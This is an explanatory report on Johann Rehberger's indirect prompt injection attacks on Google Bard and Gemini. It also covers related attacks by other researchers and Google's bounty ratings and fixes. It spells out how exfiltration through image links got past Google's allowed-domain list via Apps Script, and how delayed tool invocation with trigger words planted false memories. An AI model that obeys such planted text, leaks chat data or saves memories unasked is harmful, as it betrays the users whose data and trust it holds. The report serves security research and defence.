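# Johann Rehberger's prompt injection exploits against Google Bard and Gemini

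## Background: Rehberger, Bard and instructions hidden in documents

Bard was an AI chatbot that Google opened to the public in March 2023 and renamed Gemini in early 2024. Since the summer of 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger has published a series of attacks on it. He puts instructions in a document, an email or an image, and the assistant follows them when it reads that material for its user. Researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. Rehberger has used it to steal a user's chat history and plant false memories in Gemini. Google has fixed some of the flaws and left others in place.

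Rehberger writes as wunderwuzzi on the blog Embrace The Red, whose motto is "learn the hacks, stop the attacks". Rehberger specialises in red teaming, which means attacking an organisation's systems with its permission so that it can fix weaknesses before hostile attackers find them. Rehberger set up red teams in Microsoft's Azure Data group and at Uber, and by 2025 was Red Team Director at the games company Electronic Arts, according to the *Speaker Profile* published by the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association. Rehberger became known for research on AI assistants, done in addition to that job. In August 2026 Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, called Rehberger "one of the most credible prompt injection researchers active today". Two months earlier, Rehberger was a keynote speaker at Stanford's workshop on AI security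 (Stanford, 2026).

### How a document can give orders

A language model writes each reply from its chat context, which is all the text it receives for that reply, including earlier messages, the new request and any documents the software has fetched. Suppose a parent asks an assistant to summarise a school newsletter. The software joins the developer's standing instructions, the parent's request and the full newsletter into one stream of text and passes it to the model. If someone at the school has added a sentence to the newsletter asking any AI that summarises it to finish with a fact about penguins, the parent's summary may well end with one.

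The model followed the penguin sentence because developers train these models to follow instructions in the text they receive. This required no break-in or software malfunction. The model cannot reliably tell that it should take instructions from the parent but not from the newsletter.

In direct prompt injection, as Singh explains in *How a Prompt Injection Vulnerability Led to Data Exfiltration*, the attacker writes to the model themselves; in indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a source that the model later reads. The difference matters a good deal for security because a direct attacker mostly affects their own session, whereas an indirect attack can harm a third party who did nothing unusual, such as the parent with the newsletter.

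In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) traces the weakness to the mixing of trusted and untrusted data in a single prompt. The security company Preamble found the general problem and reported it to OpenAI in May 2022, and Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023. Rehberger also explains the limits of comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, an older flaw in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form's name field and a careless program runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that nothing in the data can run as a command. Prompt injection has no equivalent remedy, or in Rehberger's words, no "deterministic fix".

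Developers have tried to train the distinction into their models instead. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini to follow an "instruction hierarchy", meant to give the developer's instructions priority over text from less trusted sources. Rehberger tested it in July 2024 and, by Willison's summary, found that it had little impact on common injection methods. This kind of training is useful because it makes a model follow planted text less often, but an attacker can keep rewording the text until something works. The problem has persisted through several generations of models. In August 2026 Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, that he said got past its protective "auto mode" in 80% of attempts.

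### The first tests on Google's assistants

Rehberger's earliest report to Google on this subject concerned Google Docs, which in 2023 gained AI features for summarising and rephrasing documents. On 22 June 2023, he showed Google that text inside a document could make the AI produce a scam message urging the reader to call a phone number. Google had still not resolved the issue when he described it in 2024.

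In July, shortly after Google let users upload pictures for Bard to analyse, Rehberger added written instructions to an AI-generated picture and asked Bard to describe it. Bard followed the instructions and produced a Rickroll, an internet prank that surprises people with a Rick Astley song. Rehberger's 14 July post on Embrace The Red, *Image to Prompt Injection with Google Bard*, reports that the trick worked better than expected. The test did not show how well the text could be hidden from a human viewer, or whether Bard would also pick up instructions from a picture's metadata.

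This was a weak attack. Rehberger uploaded the picture himself, whereas a real attacker would have had to persuade a victim to upload it, and would have gained only a silly answer. But the test showed that anything the model can turn into words can carry an instruction, not just ordinary text.

Two months later Google gave Bard Extensions, its first name for what are now usually called tools, which are functions an assistant can call, such as searching a mailbox. Extensions let Bard look up flights and hotels, access YouTube videos, and read the user's own Gmail, Drive and Docs. Rehberger asked Bard to summarize some older videos from his own YouTube channel, and then a Google Doc. Bard followed the instructions it found there, according to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*. Rehberger was working with two other researchers, Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake, and Singh says they got their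 results less than 24 hours after the launch.

Bard's access to Gmail and Drive helped attackers more than its access to YouTube did, because anyone can email a person whose address they know, or share a Google Doc with them, without their consent. Embrace The Red raises the possibility of an attacker "force-sharing" documents with victims. The hostile text then sits in the victim's account until a search or a question to Bard pulls it into the chat context. The attacker cannot make the victim ask, which limits the attack, but an assistant that people use to search their mail will process a good share of it.

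### A way in, a way out, and a confused deputy

If planted instructions can only change what Bard writes, the worst outcome is something like the Google Docs scam message, which still has to fool a person. To do more harm, the attacker also needs a way to extract data or trigger an action.

The features that can leak data are often ordinary conveniences. A chat program may display images, and loading an image sends a request to the server that hosts it. If the image's web address contains private data, the server's owner receives that data. Rehberger used this method that September to steal chat history from Bard. He also lists links that the user clicks and link previews that a messaging program fetches by itself.

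An AI assistant takes actions through its tools. In one of Rehberger's demonstrations against ChatGPT, hidden instructions in a web page made it use a third-party plugin to turn a user's private code repositories public. An assistant that asks permission before each action is harder to exploit, though not immune. Rehberger's later technique, delayed tool invocation, makes the assistant treat an unrelated reply from the user as permission.

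Google's security staff divide the danger in much the same way. Their 2025 paper on AI agents, which Willison quotes at length, names two main risks, "rogue actions" and the disclosure of sensitive data. It attributes rogue actions largely to prompt injection, in which the model mistakes data for instructions and executes the attacker's commands "using the user's authority".

Those last words describe what computer scientists call a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate access to something and is tricked into using it for someone who doesn't. The attacker in Rehberger's scenarios doesn't have or seek the password to the victim's mailbox. Bard can read the mail because the user gave it permission. When planted text leads Bard to search the mailbox, Gmail treats the request as valid because it comes from Bard acting for the account's owner. Passwords and permission checks control who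 may read the mail, but they don't check who prompted the request.

A company can defend such an assistant through the model or through the program around it. The program is the much firmer defense, because nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions. The company can stop the program from loading images from unknown servers, or make it show the user what a tool is about to do, and with which data, before the tool runs. Rehberger recommends both measures.

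### How Google receives and rates such reports

Outside researchers report flaws like these to Google through its Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP), which has run since November 2010. They submit a form describing a workable attack, and security engineers sort the reports. Google rates the impact the researcher demonstrates and disregards theoretical impact, which gives researchers good reason to build the complete attack.

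The sorting has three possible outcomes: security vulnerability, significant abuse risk, or no issue. Google's main rules treat any design or implementation fault as a security matter if it substantially affects the confidentiality or integrity of user data. An abuse risk is a feature that works as designed but can still do damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google's *What is an abuse risk?* gives the example of a social network that lets users import their contacts. If lookups are unlimited, a spammer can use the feature to build a database of strangers. Google says a vulnerability requires a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often inherent to a useful feature and calls for protections around it.

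Prompt injection fits neither box well. A stolen chat history is plainly a loss of confidentiality. Yet the behaviour underneath, a model acting on the text in front of it, is inherent to the product in just the sense that Google reserves for abuse. The label had consequences for money, too. In the rules of early 2025 the security table ran up to $101,010, for taking over one of Google's most sensitive servers, while abuse rewards stopped at $13,337. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in a version that predates the present AI program, set the sum by two ratings:

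| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium probability | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low probability | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | public credit only |

Impact covers privacy violations, financial loss and other harm, and the number of users at risk. Probability depends on what the attacker needs beforehand and how likely the victim is to notice. An injection in a shared document that takes effect only when the victim asks the right question can score lower on probability, however bad its effects are, and one that leaves odd text on the screen can score lower still.

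Google first published criteria for AI flaws a month after Rehberger reported the Bard leak in September 2023. Google (2023) accepted prompt injections that are invisible to the victim and change the state of the victim's account or assets, as well as injections into tools whose output feeds decisions that directly affect users. It excluded jailbreaks and false statements in a user's own session. Read literally, the first criterion covers changing an account but not reading from it, so data theft had to qualify under a catch-all clause for valid security or abuse issues. In practice, Google welcomed such findings. Google (2025) counted the Bard leak among the results of a live hacking event on language models that led to 35 reports and more than $87,000 in rewards.

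The current rules date from October 2025, when Google moved AI flaws from its abuse program to a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a single set of rules with reward tables for both abuse and security. One panel now reviews every report and pays the highest sum that either table allows, so whether a flaw is labeled abuse or security matters much less than it used to.

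Google's bug bounty program still covers prompt injections that steal or change something, though press coverage of the change could easily suggest otherwise. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope, but then lists as in scope attacks that modify a victim's account, leak sensitive information without approval or persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment. The exclusion concerns content, such as getting a model to say something offensive, which Google wants reported through the product's feedback button. Google's own examples of qualifying flaws, relayed in OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to 30k*, include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Two Google employees, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo,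 again listed data theft and rogue actions caused by indirect prompt injection among the problems the program covers in *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster for the DEF CON hacking conference in 2026.

Gemini is in the top product tier, where the base reward is up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data and $15,000 for stealing data. Google suspended its separate bounty for open-source software in October 2026 because of a flood of invalid automated reports, but flaws in its AI products still go to the AI VRP (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

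Google's older policy of not paying for problems it already knows about can matter just as much. In November 2025, Rehberger and others found injection flaws in Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Willison noted that Google already listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues there. Google was working on fixes and paid nothing for further reports of these issues.

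## The 2023 Bard leak through a shared Google Doc, and its repeats in other Google products

By September 2023, Rehberger could make Bard follow instructions in a Google Doc, but he still needed a way to extract data, because Bard's responses only appeared on the user's screen. He found one in how Bard displayed images.

### A picture request that carries a message

An image's address can carry private data because the browser requests each picture by name. Second Thoughts' *Anatomy of a Hack*, which explains the Bard attack for general readers, gives the example of a puppy photo requested as cute_puppy.jpg. An attacker can have that name replaced with a sentence from someone's private conversation, and doesn't need to send back a picture. Email senders can use the same trick to see who opens a message, which is one reason Gmail sometimes waits for the reader to click "Show Images".

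Bard wrote its replies in Markdown, a plain-text notation that represents an image as a web address with a few punctuation marks around it. Bard's web page converted this notation into a real image, which the browser loaded automatically. Because the chat context included earlier messages, the model could write part of the conversation into the image's address. Rehberger had already found this image rendering leak in Microsoft's Bing Chat, and in his 2024 paper he called it one of the most common security flaws in applications built on language models.

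### Getting past Google's list of trusted domains

Rehberger's first version could get Bard to write an image link containing the conversation, but the browser refused to load an image from his server. Bard's page had a Content Security Policy (CSP), a list of the domains from which the browser may load images and other content. The browser enforces that list regardless of what the model writes, so rewording the planted text could not help.

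But the list allowed every address ending in google.com or googleusercontent.com, along with YouTube and several other Google domains. Bard presumably needed some of these to show pictures from Google's services. Rehberger looked for a page on the allowed domains that an outsider could control, and found one in Google Apps Script.

Apps Script lets people write small programs that work on their Google documents and spreadsheets, much like macros in Microsoft Office. Such a program can run whenever someone opens its web address, which starts with script.google.com. Rehberger wrote one he called the Bard Logger, which copied any text attached to its address into a Google Doc of his own. The program had to accept requests from strangers. According to Embrace The Red, he briefly thought Google didn't allow that, then found a setting that removed the login requirement.

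The browser now allowed the request because it was going to google.com. Google owned the domain, but an outsider had written the program at that address, and a list of allowed domains doesn't separate Google's own programs from outsiders' programs on the same domain.

### The demonstration

Rehberger's video begins with a user chatting with Bard. The user then brings in a Google Doc titled "The Bard2000", and the attack runs as follows:

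1. Bard fetches the document, and its text joins the earlier messages in the chat context.
2. Bard follows the instructions in the document and copies the first 20 words of the conversation into the address of an image.
3. Bard's web page turns the reply into an image, and the browser requests that image from script.google.com.
4. The Bard Logger writes the 20 words into Rehberger's own document.

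The attack, on which Thacker and Greshake collaborated, took some trial and error because an image link doesn't work if the model adds a stray space or puts it in the wrong place. Rehberger presented the instructions as a demand from the legal department to everyone reading the document, and he added four examples showing where the stolen words should go. Other chatbots had not needed examples. A postscript in the document says that he found a wording that worked on the tenth try, but he didn't report how often that wording succeeded.

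The first twenty words of a chat can reveal confidential information. Second Thoughts gives the hypothetical example of an employee who begins by telling Bard which company their employer is about to buy. An attacker could also ask for something more useful than the opening. In a test on another Google product three weeks earlier, Rehberger had the model send a summary of the whole conversation.

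Two other researchers, Roni Carta and Justin Gardner, found the same leak in Bard that September without knowing of Rehberger's work. According to Carta (2024), in *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000*, Thacker messaged them 20 minutes after Google announced Extensions. They tried to make Bard put the text of the user's latest Gmail message into an image's address, but the CSP stopped them too at first. Gardner then noticed that servers rented by Google's cloud customers also have addresses under googleusercontent.com, one of the allowed domains.

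When Carta and Gardner pointed the image at such a server, Bard refused to answer. They concluded that a filter was looking for the domain's name in their request. They got past it by disguising the domain's spelling and using a redirect page on google.com, which forwards the browser to another site. Google paid them $20,000 plus a $1,337 bonus. They had typed their instructions into Bard themselves, so they proved only that data could get out, while Rehberger also showed that a stranger's document could start the theft. Still, two teams had found different ways around the same list, which suggests that the list was too broad and that Apps Script was only one way around it.

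### What Google changed

Rehberger reported the leak on 19 September 2023. On 19 October he asked Google for an update because he wanted to show the attack at the security conference Ekoparty. Google confirmed that it had fixed the flaw and agreed to the demonstration.

Google didn't explain the fix. Rehberger saw that the CSP was unchanged and that Bard still displayed images, so he inferred that Google was now filtering Bard's output to keep data out of image addresses. This is plausible, since Carta and Gardner had run into a cruder filter a few weeks earlier. They had bypassed that filter by respelling a word, which was a reason to be cautious about the new one. Willison asked at the time how well the new protection would stand up to variations of the attack.

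In May 2024, Donato Capitella of the security company WithSecure tested Gemini Advanced, the paid version of the assistant formerly called Bard. He reports in *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin* that he sent the victim an email with planted instructions and then asked Gemini to summarise the mailbox. Every attempt to make Gemini produce an image with data in its address ended the chat session with an error. Links that carried data also failed, whether he put the data at the end of the address or in the site's name.

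Capitella did extract a secret, but only with the victim's help. The planted email made Gemini add a notice to its summary, offering an upgrade to a new version and giving an "activation code" to submit. The code was a login code that Gemini had found in another email in the mailbox and encoded so that the user wouldn't recognise it. Google classed this as an abuse risk on 30 May and said the next day that it would not fix it for the time being. Planted instructions therefore still worked in 2024, but Google had blocked the automatic route for extracting data.

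One researcher's failed attempts don't prove that nobody else could succeed, but the security company Tenable, which was also looking for a way to get data out of Gemini, came to a similar view the following year. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) reports that Gemini no longer displayed outside images or handled links as it once had, and Google had by then described a "markdown sanitizer" among its defences. Tenable's researchers instead got Gemini's browsing tool to open a page on their server with the user's saved information written into the address, so the request for the page carried the data out, as image requests once had. Google has since blocked that route too.

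### The same flaw in four other products

The Bard fix protected Bard. Rehberger found the same leak in four more Google products, and Google handled each report differently.

| Product | Reported | Google's response | Reward | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI | 30 August 2023 | Accepted the report in 22 minutes | Yes, on 16 September 2023 | Stopped displaying images and links; confirmed 19 October 2023 |
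| Colab | 29 November 2023 | Confirmed the flaw and closed the ticket in January 2024 | None | Stopped the image leak; links stayed clickable |
| NotebookLM | 4 December 2023 | Confirmed the flaw, but had no fix after 132 days | None mentioned | Stopped the image leak by 19 April 2024, days after Rehberger's public post |
| AI Studio | By early August 2024 | Gave no date for a fix | None mentioned | Displayed image code as plain text within 24 hours of a public post on X |

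Google responded fastest to one of the milder cases, a flaw in Vertex AI, its cloud service for companies that build on its models. The flaw was in Generative AI Studio, a page for trying out prompts. The page could not yet fetch outside documents, so a victim had to paste in the hostile text by hand. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* rates the severity as medium and agrees with Google's rating of the flaw as an abuse problem with high impact and low likelihood. Those ratings are worth $1,337 in the abuse reward table shown earlier, though Rehberger doesn't say what he received.

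The NotebookLM flaw was more dangerous, and Google took far longer to deal with it. Users upload files and ask questions about them, so the product routinely mixes private material with text from strangers. Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* describes a customer list in which one customer, Sarah, has written instructions into her profile description. When the user asks about Sarah, NotebookLM displays an image whose URL contains the email address and code of the customer in the row above. In a second test, Rehberger uploaded a separate file of internal sales figures, and instructions in the customer list extracted numbers from that file too.

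This meant that more people could carry out the attack. Sarah only had to edit one field about herself, as customers of many companies can, and the company's own staff then loaded the list into NotebookLM. She never sent the victim a document and had no access to the list. When Rehberger retested the attack in April 2024, it was less reliable but still worked. He published because the flaw had stayed open longer than the three or four months researchers usually allow. The NotebookLM team then contacted him directly and deployed a fix by 19 April.

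Publicity worked again with AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models. Rehberger had written about an image leak there earlier in 2024. When he retested the site that summer, the Markdown trick worked only occasionally, but he could ask the model for an HTML image instead. Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio* says HTML images may have worked all along, because the site had no CSP.

In the demonstration, a user uploads a set of employee performance reviews, one of which contains planted instructions. The model then adds an image to its reply for each file, with the file's name and a 60-word summary in the image's address. Each image is a single transparent pixel, so the user sees nothing odd while the summaries are sent out one after another. Rehberger also made the leak work with instructions shown in video frames. Willison (2024) pointed out in *Google AI Studio data exfiltration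 demo* that AI Studio was then the only place to try Google's newest model, which led a popular ranking, so people were more likely to be putting real data at risk there.

Google's official channel had given Rehberger no date for a fix. He tagged Logan Kilpatrick of Google in a post on X, Kilpatrick replied that he was on it, and within 24 hours the site was showing image code as harmless text. The fix was probably not hard, since it took only a day once the right person heard about the problem. The delays at NotebookLM and AI Studio seem to have had more to do with who received the reports and how much they cared.

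### Why a ban in the system prompt failed

Colab is Google's website for writing and running code in "notebooks", which combine code with notes and results. In November 2023 Rehberger got Colab's new AI helper to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The prompt repeatedly told the model not to display images, so somebody at Google evidently knew about the leak and had tried to prevent it with these instructions.

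The ban failed because it was just more text in the chat context, with no guaranteed priority over an attacker's text. Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* describes system instructions as "more like suggestions". Rehberger got round the ban by asking the model, without mentioning an image, to join a series of short text fragments and insert the previous message near the end. The joined text was an image link, and Colab displayed it.

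Attackers can't leak data through image links if a site refuses to display images. A prompt injection may still make the model write an image link containing the whole conversation, but the program that displays the page doesn't follow prompts. It shows the link as text, so the browser sends no request. Rehberger thought this was probably the best possible fix for Vertex AI, whose users had little need for images in replies. Removing images would be a bigger loss for an assistant that shows maps, products or holiday photos, which may be why Google filtered Bard's images instead of blocking them all.

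Colab's fix covered images but left links clickable. Rehberger had told Google that the flaw was minor only as long as users had to paste in the hostile text, and that Colab would probably start feeding notebooks to the model. Colab did so in 2024, which meant that anyone who shared a notebook could plant instructions in it. In Rehberger's new demonstration, the assistant talks like a pirate, asks for the user's name and email address, and offers a link labelled "I'm feeling lucky". Clicking it sends Rehberger those details and the notebook's source code.

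Colab did ask users to confirm before a link took them to another site, but it skipped the confirmation page when the link led to a Google address. Rehberger used Apps Script again, so his link opened without confirmation. Google had made the same assumption about its own domains in the Bard CSP, and Rehberger had shown it to be wrong at least six months earlier.

### Later leaks, and Google as the way out

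Rehberger and others kept finding data leaks through images in newer Google products. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists one in Google's programming agent Jules, and another turned up in Antigravity in November 2025. The closest match to the Bard attack was GeminiJack, a flaw that Noma Security found in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for businesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* dates the report to June 2025.

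An attacker shared a document, email or calendar entry containing hidden instructions with someone at the company. When an employee later ran an ordinary search, such as one for the company's budgets, Gemini retrieved the attacker's document among the results. It then searched the employee's other files for words like "confidential" or "salary" and put what it found into an image's address, while still giving the employee a normal answer. Google confirmed Noma's account to SecurityWeek, which reported it in *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise retrieves documents and separated it from Vertex AI Search, a related product. A year earlier, WithSecure had failed to get images past the consumer version of Gemini, so whatever protected that version had evidently not been extended to the business one.

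Other companies that relied on lists of trusted domains had the same problem as Google, sometimes because their lists included Google's domains. In December 2025 the security company PromptArmor attacked Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. Superhuman's CSP blocked images from unknown sites but allowed docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. A form's web address can contain answers, and opening that address submits them. The attacker only had to create a form and send the victim an email with instructions for the assistant. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant wrote the contents of other emails into the form's address and presented the address as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form.

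PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports that a single reply leaked parts of more than 40 emails, and that the victim did not have to open the hostile email. PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday night, and Superhuman switched off the affected features the following Monday.

A company can trim such a list of allowed domains, but it has to know what every page on every listed domain will do with a request, including pages that belong to someone else. OpenAI's list for ChatGPT included a Microsoft domain where anyone can rent storage and read the log of requests. Salesforce's list still included a domain that the company had let expire, and Willison describes how researchers registered it. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* describes how, in April 2026, PromptArmor again used a Google Form, this time to take emails from OpenAI's Codex assistant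 through an image. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

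## Delayed tool invocation and the false memories planted in Gemini

Google's image filter blocked one way of getting private data out of Bard, but planted text could still make the assistant use its tools. In November 2023, a month after Google confirmed the image fix, Rehberger tested which tools Bard would call while reading material from a stranger.

### A safeguard that covered a single turn

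Bard called some tools freely. For example, when Rehberger had it analyse an image containing instructions, it called the tools for flights, hotels and YouTube, and in one test it called four tools in a single reply. But it did not call the Workspace tool, which reads the user's Gmail, Drive and Docs. In Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, Rehberger concludes that Google had foreseen the danger and built in a rule that the assistant would not call its most sensitive tool in the same turn that untrusted content entered the chat.

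The rule made sense because an unwanted flight search only wastes a few seconds, whereas an unwanted search of someone's mailbox brings private messages into the chat, where the attacker's instructions may be able to exploit them. The rule also didn't require Google to recognise an attack. If it applied to all untrusted content, as Rehberger understood it, an attacker could not get around it with more persuasive wording. He noted that other companies had not yet adopted the idea.

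The rule was weak because it expired after one turn, while the planted text stayed in the chat context. Gemini had to be able to use Workspace again in the next turn so that users could, for example, ask for a summary of an email and then look for a related file. An attacker could therefore instruct Gemini to call the tool only when the user made another request or typed a certain word. The tool call then looked like a response to the user. Rehberger named this technique delayed tool invocation.

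In both of Rehberger's demonstrations, Gemini first repeats the planted instruction in its reply. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes a design that helps explain why this is useful to an attacker. By early 2025, Gemini had a coordinating model and separate agents for Gmail, Calendar and other services. Each agent kept its context private and passed only its output to the coordinating model, and only that model could start another agent. This should have kept a hostile email away from the other tools. But if the email could get the Gmail agent to include an instruction in its output, the instruction reached the coordinating model, which could call all of them.

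### The email demonstration

Rehberger published the technique in early 2024 with a two-turn example. In an email to the victim, the attacker tells Gemini that everything so far was only an introduction and that the real content is a passage for it to print. The passage is an instruction that, when the user makes a new request, Gemini should search the user's Drive for a document about cats and print it in full.

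In the first turn, the victim asks Gemini about the email. Gemini fetches it and prints the planted passage in its reply. It does not search Drive, so the safeguard has worked. When the victim asks something else in the second turn, Gemini calls the Workspace tool, finds the document about cats and copies it into the chat, although the victim never asked for it.

The attacker still gains nothing, because the document appears only on its owner's screen and Google had already fixed the image leak. Rehberger therefore called the impact limited. He said it would become high if someone found a new way to get data out, or if Google gave the assistant tools that could write or post content as well as read it.

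He had reported the bypass to Google in November 2023. Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue but did not make clear what it would do. According to Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini's long-term memory*, Google took no further step against delayed invocation because nobody knew of a remaining way to extract the data. That was defensible at the time, but it left Google relying on two conditions that were likely to change, since companies keep adding tools to their assistants and researchers keep finding leaks. Tenable demonstrated a new leak in 2025 through Gemini's browsing tool, and by then Gemini also had a tool that could write data.

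### False memories from a document about Einstein

The new tool saved facts to Gemini's long-term memory. Google at first offered the feature only to subscribers of Gemini Advanced, so in the autumn of 2024 Rehberger paid for a month to try it. He found that the existing safeguard seemed to cover the memory tool too: Gemini generally would not save a memory while it was processing untrusted data. The safeguard also had the same gap. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published in February 2025, gives the attack in full:

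1. The user uploads a document and asks Gemini to summarise it. Nearly all of it is ordinary text about Albert Einstein, but the attacker has put instructions at the top.
2. Gemini writes a normal summary. Following the planted instructions, it adds a sentence about saving certain facts as memories if the user types "yes", "sure" or "no".
3. Gemini ends its reply by saying that it has more material on Einstein, some of it unique, and asks whether the user would like to learn more.
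4. The user answers the question. Gemini treats the answer as the condition in the planted sentence and calls the memory tool.

Gemini saved that the user's nickname was Wunderwuzzi, that he was 102 years old, that he liked ice cream and cookies, and that he believed the Earth was flat. These facts appeared on his "saved info" page, and Gemini used them when he asked how old he was. Saved memories carry over to new chats, so the false ones would keep affecting Gemini's answers long after the user had forgotten the document. Fudzilla reports that in a demonstration video, Gemini also saved that the user lived in a simulated world like the one in *The Matrix*.

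The attack works because a user who answers "yes" means "tell me more about Einstein", while Gemini connects the word with the instruction to save the false facts. Rehberger made "no" a trigger as well, so declining didn't help. Common words suit the attack better than rare ones because a direct question makes a short reply likely, and his three trigger words cover most of the short replies people give.

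A careful user could have caught the attack. The planted sentence was visible in the summary, between the text about Einstein and the closing question. When Gemini saved the memories, it also displayed a notice with a link to the "saved info" page, where the user could read the false entries. Rehberger describes this notice as clear.

But both warnings depend on the user paying attention at the right moment. People often ask for a summary because they don't want to read closely, and the notice appears only when Gemini is already using the memory tool. Someone who misses it has little reason to check the page later. Rehberger also expects planted sentences to become harder to spot as models handle more text and write longer replies.

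### How likely was a real attack?

Google classed the flaw as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact, the only combination in its reward table that paid nothing. It told Ars Technica that the likelihood was low because an attacker had to use phishing or another trick to get the user to summarise a malicious document and then trigger the planted instruction.

Rehberger agrees that the attack is "a bit of a social engineering/phishing attack", but he thinks it is probably not hard to get a user to continue a conversation. He has a point, because the victim has to do much less than in ordinary phishing. A phisher usually has to persuade someone to type a password into a fake site, which many people have learned not to do. Here the victim only has Gemini summarise a document and then answers a question, which is how Google meant Gemini to be used. Rehberger showed that the attack could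 work, but he did not measure how often it did or how many users would notice the odd sentence.

Nassi and colleagues took nearly the opposite view of the likelihood, rating Rehberger's false memory attack "very likely", the highest level on their scale. It was one of 14 attack scenarios against Gemini that they scored using a risk standard adapted from the car industry. Their likelihood score averages six factors, including the attacker's equipment, skill and preparation time, each rated from 0 to 3. An attacker needed only a laptop, the skills of a computing graduate, the victim's email address and less than a day's work.

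That rating may be slightly too high. It assumes that the victim triggers the attack by doing something common, such as asking about recent email, but the scale gives a lower score when the victim has to ask about a document. That lower score would put the memory attack near the border between "likely" and "very likely". More importantly, the two ratings partly measure different things. The scale measures how easy an attack is to carry out and, unlike Google's rules, leaves out the chance that the victim notices.

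Nassi and colleagues also relied on Rehberger's demonstration instead of repeating it. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a follow-up to their work, says that the team couldn't get delayed invocation to save a memory in the earlier research and suspected that the memory feature had a stricter check. They usually planted their text in calendar invitations rather than uploaded documents, so their failure doesn't contradict Rehberger's result, but it suggests that the attack was less dependable than a "very likely" rating implies.

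There is more evidence now than in early 2025 that people would plant memories in AI assistants in practice. Microsoft (2026) searched the links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts that tried to plant promotional memories. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including a security vendor. Typically, a website offered a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Website owners can easily add such buttons with free software.

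These companies didn't use Rehberger's method. Their instructions arrived in the user's own prompt after a click, so they didn't need to hide anything in a document or wait for a later turn. Microsoft found that the results varied between assistants and over time, and it reported no successful change to Gemini's memory. The findings are therefore weak evidence of how often Rehberger's attack would succeed, but they do show that ordinary companies, not only criminals, see a commercial benefit in changing what an assistant remembers. When Google explained why it considered the probability low, it mentioned how hard it was to trick the user but not how many people might want to try.

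### How much harm could a false memory do?

Google's low impact rating is understandable, since it counts the number of users at risk. Only paying subscribers had the memory feature, each attack needed a particular person to open a document, and nothing private left the account. Rehberger objects that the effect on one person can still be significant, because false information may influence later conversations and decisions.

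Nassi and colleagues side with Google here, rating the memory attack a low overall risk, the only one of their 14 scenarios to rank so low. But they describe the psychological harm of disinformation as minor in their discussion and list the impact as negligible in their table of results. In their own grid, a "very likely" attack with minor impact is a medium risk.

They also gave a higher rating, medium, to an attack in which Gemini recommended a Kickstarter project during a single chat. Yet they mention that an attacker could save the same kind of recommendation in Gemini's long-term memory, where it would apply to every later chat. It's hard to see why the permanent version should be less serious. The low rating makes sense for a false age or a belief in a flat Earth, which the user would probably notice and dismiss, but much less for a subtle preference for one investment or source of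 medical advice.

Several of the prompts Microsoft found were for health and financial sites. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a summary button and weeks later commits millions to a supplier because the assistant strongly recommends it. Microsoft documents no loss of this kind, but the example shows that a believable false memory is worse than an absurd one because the user has no reason to connect the advice with a page they visited weeks before.

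Rehberger had already shown with ChatGPT that a planted memory could leak data as well as mislead. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* (2024) says that OpenAI closed his May 2024 report on false memories as a model safety issue, not a security issue. A month later he sent OpenAI a demonstration in which the planted memory was an instruction to leak data. According to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024), this instruction could make the ChatGPT app for Mac send an attacker everything the user typed and every reply, including those in future chats. OpenAI fixed the leak in September 2024.

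Rehberger didn't show the same thing in Gemini, where Google had blocked the image route that the ChatGPT attack used. That is a good reason to rate the Gemini flaw lower than the ChatGPT one, but a weaker reason to call its impact low outright, because that rating depends on nobody finding another way to leak data.

### Rehberger's remedies and Google's later response

Rehberger advises users to check their saved information regularly and to be careful with documents from people they don't trust. His advice to Google would do more good because it doesn't rely on every user staying alert. He recommends that Gemini ask for explicit confirmation before saving a memory. Once untrusted data has entered the chat context, it should also ask before every sensitive tool call, which would extend the one-turn safeguard to the rest of the conversation.

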